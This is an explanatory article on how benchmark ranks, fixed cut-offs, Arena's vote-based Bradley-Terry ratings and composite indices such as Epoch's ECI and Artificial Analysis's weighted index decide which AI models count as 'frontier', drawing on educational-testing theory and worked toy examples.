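# Benchmark leaderboards and thresholds for declaring frontier AI capability

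## What a rank says and what a cut-off says

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models. Some leaderboards rank models by their score on one benchmark, some by an index that combines many benchmarks, and some by the votes of users who have compared the models' answers. A cut-off is the score at which a model changes category, like the pass mark in an exam.

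Companies, auditors, researchers and lawmakers use ranks and cut-offs to decide which models to call "frontier" models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability of its time, though definitions differ on how near it must be. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, describes frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time. He lists seven as of May 2026, each from a different company, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. He gives no minimum score or rank for inclusion, so readers cannot tell why he left other models out.

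Calling a model "frontier" has commercial and regulatory consequences. First place on a leaderboard helps a developer sell its model. AI industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum admit firms because they build frontier models, and auditors of frontier developers need to know which firms those are. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Sexton reports, provide for incident reports and published assessments of a model's risks, though both laws define the models they cover mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. Companies' own safety frameworks tie extra safeguards to described abilities, such as materially helping someone to build a weapon. Benchmarks inform many of these decisions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, lists deployment, policy and regulation among their uses.

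### Comparing with others, comparing with a task

A runner who comes third in a race learns how she did against the other runners, and in a slow field a slow runner can come third. A learner driver passes the road test by doing what the examiner requires, however the other candidates drive. Written examinations differ in the same way. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, a monograph on pass marks in American education, points out that civil-service examinations had no pass mark, contrary to what most people suppose. Officials ranked the candidates and filled the jobs from the top of the list. The written test for a driving licence did have a pass mark, usually around 90% of the questions.

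Specialists in educational testing call the race and the civil-service list norm-referenced, because they read each result against the results of others. The driving test is criterion-referenced: the examiner reads the result against a fixed description of what the candidate must do. Robert Glaser, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, made the distinction widely known in 1963 with a short article in *American Psychologist*, "Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes". (Glass traces the term to a chapter that Glaser wrote with David Klaus a year earlier.)

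Glaser came to the idea through a practical problem, which the testing specialist James Popham recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for teachers. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews by comparing each one with earlier trainees. This worked well because the scores spread over the whole range and the military needed to choose the best applicants for a limited number of places. In the late 1950s he took up programmed instruction, in which students work through small steps and must get each one right before they go on. Its practitioners revised their materials until almost every student learned almost everything. The scores then bunched at the top of the scale, so comparing students with one another was no longer useful.

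Glaser's remedy was to compare the student with the task. He pictured a continuum of achievement from no proficiency to perfect performance, with particular behaviours defining each point. A score places the student on that continuum and so gives information about competence that is "independent of reference to the performance of others", in a phrase Glass quotes.

AI benchmarks regularly run into Glaser's difficulty. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the highest observed and too similar to tell the models apart reliably. On their index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. They add in a footnote that saturation is not always bad, since on a valid benchmark it means that one can consider the task "solved". On a criterion-referenced reading, then, the bunched scores that prevent a ranking mean that all the top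 models can do the task. But the 29 may include benchmarks where the top models do equally badly, because the index measures how tightly the top five models cluster, and they can also cluster at a low score.

The two labels therefore describe ways of interpreting a score, and apply only loosely to tests themselves. In the ASCD article, Popham illustrates this with a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. If a pupil spells 90% of the test words correctly, we can infer that she has mastered about 90% of the list. The same score might put her at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well other pupils spell.

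### Five models, one test

Suppose two people use a benchmark of 200 software faults to decide which of five models to call frontier models. One gives the label to the three models that repair the most faults. The other gives it to every model that repairs at least 160 faults, or 80%.

| Model | Faults repaired | Score | Rank | In the top three? | At 80% or above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 164 | 82% | 1 | yes | yes |
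| Birch | 156 | 78% | 2 | yes | no |
| Cedar | 142 | 71% | 3 | yes | no |
| Dogwood | 120 | 60% | 4 | no | no |
| Elm | 90 | 45% | 5 | no | no |

Now a sixth developer releases Fir, which repairs 182 faults and scores 91%. Under the top-three rule, Fir enters, Ash and Birch stay, and Cedar loses its place. Cedar still repairs 142 faults, and people can get the same use or harm out of it as before. Under the 80% rule, Fir joins Ash, and no other model's status changes.

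If each of the original five models instead improved by 24 faults, or 12 percentage points, Ash would score 94%, Birch 90%, Cedar 83%, Dogwood 72% and Elm 57%. The order would not change, so the top-three rule would still select Ash, Birch and Cedar. The 80% rule, which previously selected only Ash, would now select all three.

A model's rank is one plus the number of models that score higher. Its status under the top-three rule therefore depends on every score in the table, while its status under the 80% rule depends only on its own score. If all the scores rise or fall but their order stays the same, no rank changes, so a leaderboard position cannot show progress that the whole field makes together.

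The top-three rule also has a quota. Barring ties, it produces three frontier models whether the best of them repairs 190 faults or nine. A fixed cut-off has no quota, so in a field of five it may admit none or all of the models. NCpedia's *Criterion referenced assessment*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of North Carolina, includes this lack of a quota in its definition for schools, where all students may earn the highest grade if they all meet the criteria.

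Whether that is an advantage depends on the purpose. "Frontier" is a comparative word, and a cut-off that every model has passed no longer identifies the leaders. But someone deciding on safeguards needs to know what each model can do, regardless of how it ranks. All five models need safeguards if all five can help an attacker, and first place alone is no reason to require them. Suppose the 200 tasks were steps in breaking into a computer network, and the five models completed nine, eight, six, three and one of them. Under the top-three rule, three would still count as frontier models, though on this evidence none would be of much help to an attacker. Likewise, a company whose software must repair 95% of faults without supervision can use none of the models in the table, including the one in first place.

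Glaser and Silver (1994), in *Assessment, Testing, and Instruction*, draw a related distinction between tests that select people and tests that record what they have learned. A selection test has to predict who will do well later, while a test of learning has to describe the performance itself, so its content matters most. A buyer choosing one model out of five to pay for has a selection problem, and a rank is useful if success on the benchmark predicts success in the buyer's own work. A safety team deciding whether a model may be released needs a description of the model's performance.

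### Where the number comes from

Nobody has explained why the cut-off should be 80%. At 75%, Birch would count as a frontier model, and at 70%, so would Cedar.

Glass thought this trouble was general, and that cut-offs had entered criterion-referenced testing more or less by accident. Glaser had written mostly about degrees of competence. Robert Mager's influential 1962 handbook asked teachers to state a minimum acceptable performance for every objective, such as solving at least seven simple linear equations in thirty minutes. Later writers conflated the two, and people began to say "the criterion" when they meant the pass mark. Glaser's wording had left some room for this. In *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, Livingston (1980) found two ideas in the 1963 article, setting an absolute standard and describing the behaviour under test, and noted that different successors stressed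 different ones. Popham, whom Glass holds partly responsible for the confusion, conceded in the ASCD article that his 1969 paper had failed to take a clear stance. By 2014 he held that the criterion is the skill or body of knowledge, separate from the level somebody demands.

Separating the criterion from the level matters for AI. In the toy case, the criterion is the repair of software faults of a certain kind, and 80% is a level on it. A model that reaches that level has shown that it can repair such faults, but the result bears on a danger only if somebody has shown that these tasks stand in for the dangerous work. Even a criterion that names the right skill can be too vague. Popham gives the example of a plan to report whether students could read "increasingly complex literary and informational texts". He expected such reports to baffle teachers. Testers had earlier given too much detail,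 writing three to five single-spaced pages on one skill, which busy teachers did not read.

Glass complained that nobody could derive the levels. He had met one expert who always required right answers to two-thirds of the questions, another who insisted on 70% and a third who was proud of requiring 90%, and none of them asked how hard the questions would be. He then compared two questions from a reading test for American second-graders, both testing whether a child could recognise the spelling "ir". 56% of the children marked the right word when the choices were "firm", "form" and "farm", and 88% did when they were "girl", "goal" and "grill". Requiring eight right answers out of ten would be harsh on a test full of questions like "firm" and mild on one full of questions like "girl", though both would nominally test the same skill.

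Asking experts to judge each question more carefully does not remove the problem. Glass describes a 1976 study by Andrews and Hecht in which eight judges used two methods to set a pass mark for the same 180-question professional certifying exam. In Leo Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a barely passing candidate ought to reject, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. In Robert Ebel's method, they sort the questions by relevance and difficulty, and state what share of each group a barely passing candidate should get right. The Nedelsky method gave a pass mark of 46%, and the Ebel method gave 69%.

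Glass worked out what the gap would do to the candidates:

- He assumed that the average candidate gets half the questions right, which is 90, and that scores follow a bell curve running from pure guesswork (45 right) to perfection (180).
- That range covers about six standard deviations, so one standard deviation is (180 − 45) / 6 = 22.5 questions.
- A pass mark of 69% is about 124 questions, some one and a half standard deviations above the average, and about 7% of candidates pass.
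- A pass mark of 46% is about 83 questions, a third of a standard deviation below the average, and about 63% pass.

The pass rates are based on Glass's assumptions rather than real candidates' results. The 23-point gap between the pass marks doesn't depend on those assumptions, because the same judges produced both marks for the same examination.

He concluded that ability varies gradually, with no sensible line between competent and incompetent scores. He compared "minimal competence" to the "minimal lethal dose", which the pharmacologist J. W. Trevan had attacked in 1927, arguing that no dose kills all the animals while a slightly smaller one kills none.

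That seems right about ability, but people still have to make decisions. A licensing office has to accept or reject each applicant, and a company has to release a model or hold it back. A cut-off that is arbitrary within a range can still be worth having if the people who set it do so in advance and say which kind of mistake they would rather make. Glass considered this reply and thought that weighing the two kinds of mistake only disguised the arbitrariness. Ranking is open to the same objection, since nobody has said why it should be the top three rather than the top four. Glass does establish that a percentage on its own is not a standard. Anyone who announces that 80% makes a frontier model should explain how hard the tasks are and what happens at 80% that does not happen at 70%.

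### A cut-off taken from another model

One way to avoid giving that account is to take the number from other people's results. Glass called this practice "pure norm-referencing" and found two American states doing it. California let students over 16 leave high school early if they passed an examination, and set the pass mark at the median graduating senior's score. Arizona required school-leavers to read at a level of "9.0 grade-equivalent units". That number was the median score of ninth-graders in September, though it looks like a description of how well a person can read.

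In AI, the same device takes the form of a reference model, a named model whose score serves as the cut-off. Suppose a rule counts a model as frontier if it does at least as well as Cedar. The drafters can look up Cedar's score once and write 71% into the rule, or they can have testers rerun Cedar whenever the question comes up and use the new score. These two rules behave differently in the two earlier cases, where Fir arrives and where all five models improve by 12 points.

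| Rule | Frontier at the start | After Fir arrives | After all five improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Fir, Ash, Birch | Ash, Birch, Cedar |
| 80% or above | Ash | Fir, Ash | Ash, Birch, Cedar |
| Cedar's original 71% or above | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Fir, Ash, Birch, Cedar | Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood |
| Cedar's latest score or above | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Fir, Ash, Birch, Cedar | Ash, Birch, Cedar |

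Glass's phrase needs a small correction. A cut-off frozen at 71% comes from a comparison, but afterwards it works like any other fixed number. Any number of models can meet it, Cedar keeps its status when Fir arrives, and Dogwood gains the label by improving. Its meaning is still relative, because 71% is where one product stood on the day of the test, and nobody chose it for something a model can do at 71% but not at 70%. A cut-off that uses Cedar's latest score is entirely relative and, like the ranking, doesn't show progress when all the models improve together. Other definitions compare a model with those available twelve months earlier.

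A reference model can still make a cut-off more informative, because people have used the model. If researchers have studied Cedar closely and found, say, that it could do a junior programmer's repairs unaided, then "at least as good as Cedar" tells readers some of what a model can do, which a bare percentage does not, and the cut-off comes close to being a criterion in Glaser's sense. Without such a study, the cut-off looks like the pass mark of a driving test but isn't tied to any known ability. It also becomes outdated. As new models appear, most of them will reach 71%, until the rule classes nearly every model on the market as frontier and its drafters have to pick a new reference. They will then be deciding again how far behind the leaders a model may fall.

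## How leaderboards built on user votes rank models

Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, ranks models by asking its users which of two answers they prefer. It has no fixed tasks and no answer key, unlike the toy example, in which five models faced a fixed set of software faults and each repair either worked or failed. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and then became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

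### From a prompt to a vote

A user types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings, and the site draws a new pair after each vote, even within the same chat.

The draw isn't purely random. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy document, gives publicly available models roughly equal chances but lets the company draw new and leading models more often. To keep this from tilting the results, Arena gives less weight to battles between models that appear often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. (Developers can also enter unreleased variants under code names, which helps them to find the version that voters like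 best.)

Arena discards some votes, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it strengthened two of its filters in July 2025. One filter limits how much prompts that many people submit are counted, and this removes about 10% of votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. A later filter excludes people who seem to vote arbitrarily.

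The pool of voters has changed too. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into battles, and since May it has counted those votes. The prompts in these chats are longer, harder and more often about code. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It now estimates both effects and subtracts them.

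### From votes to ratings

A plain percentage of wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for comparisons made in pairs. Each competitor has a single rating, R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

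The 400 comes from the Elo system for ranking chess players. For a lead of 10 points, the exponent is −10/400, or −0.025. Ten to that power is about 0.944, so the leader should win about 1/1.944, or 51.4%, of the votes.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) against Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) |
| 10 | 51.4% | |
| 34 | 54.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon against Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) |
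| 100 | 64.0% | |
| 222 | 78.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model |

These shares count a tie as half a win for each side. Arena's calculation does the same, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

Arena's software infers the ratings from the votes. Suppose voters preferred model Ash to Birch in 60 votes out of 100, and Birch to Cedar in 60 out of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points. Ash is therefore rated 70 points above Birch and 141 above Cedar, and the formula predicts that Ash would win 69% of votes against Cedar, even though voters have never compared the two. The same method can place a new model on the same scale as one that Arena retired years ago.

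Now suppose that Ash and Cedar split 100 votes evenly. No three ratings can reproduce all the results. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the ratings under which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, here 110 for Ash, 100 for Birch and 90 for Cedar. That puts Ash 23 points above Birch and Birch 23 above Cedar. The formula now gives Ash 53% against Birch, where it won 60%, and 57% against Cedar, where it won 50%. Perhaps Cedar is good at exactly the things Ash does badly, which a single rating per model can't represent.

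Arena first used Elo, the chess rating method, which adjusts two models' ratings after each vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023) announced the move to Bradley-Terry, which fits all the votes together.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. The scale therefore needs a fixed point, and in the version that Huang and colleagues describe, Arena set the rating of an old open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. A rating of 1,527 measures how a model fares against other models among these voters. It is entirely norm-referenced, with no equivalent of the 80% of faults repaired in the toy benchmark.

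### From ratings to ranks

Different voters would have produced slightly different ratings, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each rating. If the voting were repeated many times and an interval calculated each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rating. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced its open-source ranking code, gives an example from a set of released votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 1,124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, so the interval ran from 1,117.61 to 1,130.53.

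New models have wider intervals. If a model has 1,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, its win rate is uncertain by about 3.1 percentage points either way, or about 22 rating points. On the November board, 22 points separated first place from roughly sixth. Using direct comparisons alone, it would take about 9,500 votes between Carbon and Argon to distinguish a 51.0% win rate from an even split.

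Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of ratings, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places the model could hold, and Arena defines it as follows:

- The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of this model's interval.

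Suppose, for illustration, that every interval on the November board extended five points either way.

| Model | Rating | Assumed interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,522–1,532 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 1,515–1,525 | 2 | 1–4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 1,507–1,517 | 3 | 2–7 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 1,507–1,517 | 4 | 2–7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 1,502–1,512 | 5 | 3–12 |

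Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. On these numbers, Carbon and Neon are tied because both could be second, even though their intervals don't overlap. The raw rank, by contrast, separates Neon from Muse Wonder, although their rounded ratings are the same.

Since July 2026, Arena has been able to rate a new model before anyone has voted on it. It trains another model on past votes to predict which answer people would prefer, and uses those predictions until enough human votes arrive. In Arena's own test on models released after April 2026, this method picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their true ratings were over 10 points apart. Arena also says that live voting cannot statistically distinguish models within five points of each other.

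### Separating the prompts and removing the style

One overall rating mixes requests for poems with questions about contract law, so Arena also fits ratings to subsets of the votes. There are separate boards for coding, images, documents and search. In November 2025 it added eight occupational boards, such as medicine and healthcare, and an Expert board for the most demanding prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. (Its Agent board, launched in June 2026, works differently and draws on how models behave during long tasks, such as how often users have to correct them.)

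Because expert votes make up only 5.5% of the total, a model can lead the Expert board and still trail overall. Suppose Ash beats Birch in 60% of expert votes but in only 49% of the rest. Ash then wins 0.055 × 60% + 0.945 × 49%, or 49.6%, of all votes. Birch leads the general board by about three rating points, while Ash leads the Expert board by 70.

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) examined why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and attributed this partly to people's preference for long answers with plenty of headings, lists and bold type. LMSYS added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in length and formatting between the two answers, and used all the battles to estimate how much each feature affected votes.

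Suppose a model called Ash wins 56% of its votes against another called Birch, which gives it a lead of 42 rating points, but Ash's answers are always longer. If that much extra length adds 30 points on average, whichever model writes the answer, adjusting for length reduces Ash's lead to 12. When LMSYS applied its actual adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models, and Arena reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

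The adjustment can penalize useful detail, because a regression on length can't distinguish it from padding. And if users do find a well-laid-out answer more helpful, it is odd to deduct points for the layout. The adjusted board seems the better guide to what the models know, and the unadjusted one to which answers people will like. In August 2025 Arena left the adjustment off its search board by default, because style seemed to affect search answers differently. Arena has also developed other adjustments, each of which can change the ranking without any new votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, introduced one for emotional tone, and Arena now offers one for factual accuracy.

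### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues tested how much a leaderboard depends on a few votes. Trying every set of deletions would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, starting with the closest pairs on either side of a given rank. They then deleted the votes that contributed most and refitted all the ratings, which confirmed every change of rank they report. This method can miss smaller sets of votes that would have the same effect.

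In a released set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough to change the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five. Other rankings varied widely.

| Ranking | Judges | Votes or matches deleted to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
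| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Upsets like these affect a Bradley-Terry fit more than other losses do. A model rated 300 points above its opponent is expected to win 85% of the time, so a loss puts it 0.85 wins below expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally rated model.

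The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and deleting two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The two leaders were also versions of the same model, so they differed little to begin with, and a reader who had checked the confidence intervals would have called them tied. They are still adjacent on the November 2026 leaderboard, in 283rd and 284th place.

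The intervals don't fully solve the problem, though. Huang and colleagues also tested ranks derived from the intervals, and found leaderboards on which a model was alone in first place until they removed a small fraction of votes. An interval accounts for random variation among votes of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether the result depends on a few unusual votes. They also describe a related study in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced 10% of votes with coin flips and found that this could move two models by up to five places.

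MT-bench had the most stable rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. The small number of models may also explain it. Their MT-bench data covered only six, and the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies. With fewer models, there are fewer near-ties that a handful of votes could reverse. The study cannot separate these two explanations.

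LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the critique left out confidence intervals, and says that repeated entries of the same model score within a reasonable interval of each other. That is a fair defence of the ratings, but it gives less support to anyone who declares a winner from raw rank alone.

### What the voters are judging

The founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, aimed to measure human satisfaction, which they called "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in *Chatbot Arena*, a set of conference slides. There is a good case for measuring it, because the prompts come from people who want something, new prompts arrive all the time, and there is no maximum score at which the best models would cluster. For a company choosing a chatbot for the general public, a ranking by satisfaction may be close to what it needs.

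User satisfaction depends on who is asking and what they ask. The current text leaderboard displays the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and when the founders sorted earlier prompts by topic, the sixteen largest groups included poetry and film recommendations. Models may differ very little on such requests and more on harder questions, but many voters can't check the answers to harder questions, and a confidently worded mistake can beat a correct answer worded more tentatively.

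A different group of voters can rank the same models differently. Scale AI, a data company, runs a rival board called Showdown, which also uses Bradley-Terry ratings and adjusts for style. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (September 2025) ranked GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. Arena's November 2026 board has them in the opposite order, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 92nd and GPT-5 Chat at 126th. The boards are fourteen months apart and their adjustments differ, so the voters may not be the whole explanation.

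Arena is even further from measuring dangerous abilities. Its users don't vote on whether a model could break into a computer network, and they could hardly tell from one answer in a chat.

The board can also mislead readers about which laboratories are at the frontier. In November 2026 the top fifteen entries all came from Google, Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI had none, although Arena had added its GPT-6 Astra in September. A rule that counted only the developers of those fifteen entries as frontier developers would leave out OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 was among the seven models Sexton listed in May. As the first table shows, the gap between first and fifteenth place means that the first model would win 55 of every 100 votes between the two.

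### First place as "the best model"

Arena labels its top-rated model "Frontier". It describes a cheaper model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, as offering "Near-frontier performance at 1/10th the price". MiMo-V2.6-Pro is 46 points behind the leader, so it should lose about 57 of every 100 votes between them. Further down the same page, a list headed "On the frontier" includes Granite 4.1 8B, which is rated 1,305. That list uses "frontier" in the economic sense, meaning that no model on the board offers a better rating for less money.

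Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, take bets on which model will rank first. Under one set of contract terms, Kalshi, an American exchange, paid out on the "top-ranked" model by Arena's earlier measure of rank, which corresponds to the best rank in today's spread. Several models could share first place on that measure, so Kalshi broke ties by rating, then number of votes, then release date.

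Its competitor Polymarket takes bets on which company has the best model. According to the rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the market pays out on the company in first place on the Arena leaderboard. A related market for December 2025, described in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, specified the default table, with the style adjustment on, so the result also depended on how Arena adjusts for formatting such as bulleted lists.

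DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* put trading in the November 2026 market at about $1.95 million across two venues, a modest sum, with Google at 97.25% on Polymarket. Reports of the odds can leave out the market's rules. The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, a newsletter item, told readers that Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of "having the best AI model by the end of March". In Polymarket's market for the end of 2026, if two companies are still tied after the other tie-breaks, the one whose name comes first alphabetically is counted as having the best AI model.

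## How composite indices put models on one scale

A composite index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, computes its index by fitting a statistical model to the available benchmark results, which lets it compare models that have never been run on the same test. Arena can similarly rate two models that have never been compared directly, because both have been compared with some of the same opponents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, instead runs the same nine tests on every model and takes a weighted average.

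### Why one benchmark is not enough

If two models both score zero on a benchmark, one of them may still be much better than the other, and the same goes for two models that get everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index, assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve between these extremes:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

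Each model has one capability and each benchmark has one difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how fast scores rise around that point. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range, and it saturates soon after models enter that range.

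Suppose the benchmark of 200 software faults has a slope of 1.

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score | Faults repaired | Extra faults repaired with one more unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 4 | 6 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 24 | 30 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 100 | 46 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 176 | 14 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 196 | 2 |

In the middle of a benchmark's range, a one-unit gain in capability adds 46 repairs, which is easy to detect. Near the top, the same gain adds only two, and a couple of errors in the answer key could hide it. An index avoids this problem by using easy benchmarks to separate weak models and hard ones to separate strong models, and by estimating how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty.

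### Two models with no test in common

Suppose Ash has taken only an easy test and Birch only a hard one, while Cedar has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 73% | – |
| Cedar | 88% | 27% |
| Birch | – | 50% |

We set the easy test's difficulty at 0 and assume for now that both slopes are 1. We then convert a score to a distance on the scale by taking the natural logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. For Ash, that is ln(73/27), or about 1.

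- Ash is 1 unit above the easy test, so its capability is 1.
- Cedar is 2 units above the easy test, so its capability is 2.
- Cedar is 1 unit below the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is 3.
- Birch is level with the hard test, so its capability is 3.

Birch is therefore two units ahead of Ash. The formula also predicts that Ash would score 12% on the hard test and Birch would score 95% on the easy one. Anyone can check the comparison by running those tests.

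These estimates depend on the assumed slopes, though. If the hard test's slope were 2, Cedar's score of 27% would put its capability only half a unit below the test's difficulty. The test's difficulty and Birch's capability would both be 2.5, and Birch's lead over Ash would shrink to 1.5. Cedar's results are consistent with either slope, so checking which is right requires a second model that has taken both tests. If Dogwood scores 95% on the easy test, for example, it should score 50% on the hard test with the original slope and 73% with a slope of 2.

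Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings. Difficulty was hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model did well on them and nearly all the scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve. The researchers think they probably overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks.

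### Anchors, minimum data and uncertainty

Like Arena's ratings, these capabilities need a fixed point. They also need a fixed unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

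Epoch AI scales its published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, much as the Celsius scale was set using the freezing and boiling points of water. The zero is arbitrary, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch estimates all the scores jointly, so a model's score can shift slightly when new results for other models are added.

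Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. A single result can reveal very little about a model's capability, especially near the maximum score. On a test with a slope of 1, a score of 97% puts a model 3.5 units above the test's difficulty and a score of 99% puts it 4.6 above, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Four results can also mislead, since developers may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch tries to offset this by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results for others from independent leaderboards.

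The paper's error bars show how far one model's capability can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse, so they measure sensitivity, not probability. Epoch AI has since published 90% intervals, listing o1 at 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7), the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) and o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). Each model set a record when it came out, but the intervals of consecutive record holders in this list overlap. Overlap alone doesn't show that two models are equal, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty can shift both scores in the same direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method that lets Epoch compare models directly and gives the uncertainty estimates a sounder basis.

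### Averaging with chosen weights

A weighted average requires a result for every model on every test, and someone has to choose the weights, but it doesn't require fitting a curve. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weights for version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which dates from November 2026.

| Category (25% each) | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
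|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce documents for long business projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out office workflows across several apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change the code of open-source projects |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete tasks at a command line |
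| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Complete scientific tasks at a command line |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recall facts without making them up |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer difficult reasoning and knowledge questions |

Raschka (2026), in notes for an online gallery of model designs, gives category scores for Mistral Large 4 on version 5.0: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. A quarter of each adds up to 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. (The two can differ by more, because Artificial Analysis freezes one component of the official total.)

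Two months earlier, in September, the index weighted agents and general knowledge at 30% each and coding and scientific reasoning at 20% each, according to Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 4.3. If we apply those weights to the same four scores, treating knowledge work as the successor to agents, Mistral Large 4 rises to 28.1. A model that scored 27 in every category would beat Mistral Large 4 under the equal weights but lose to it under the September weights, with no change in either model's answers.

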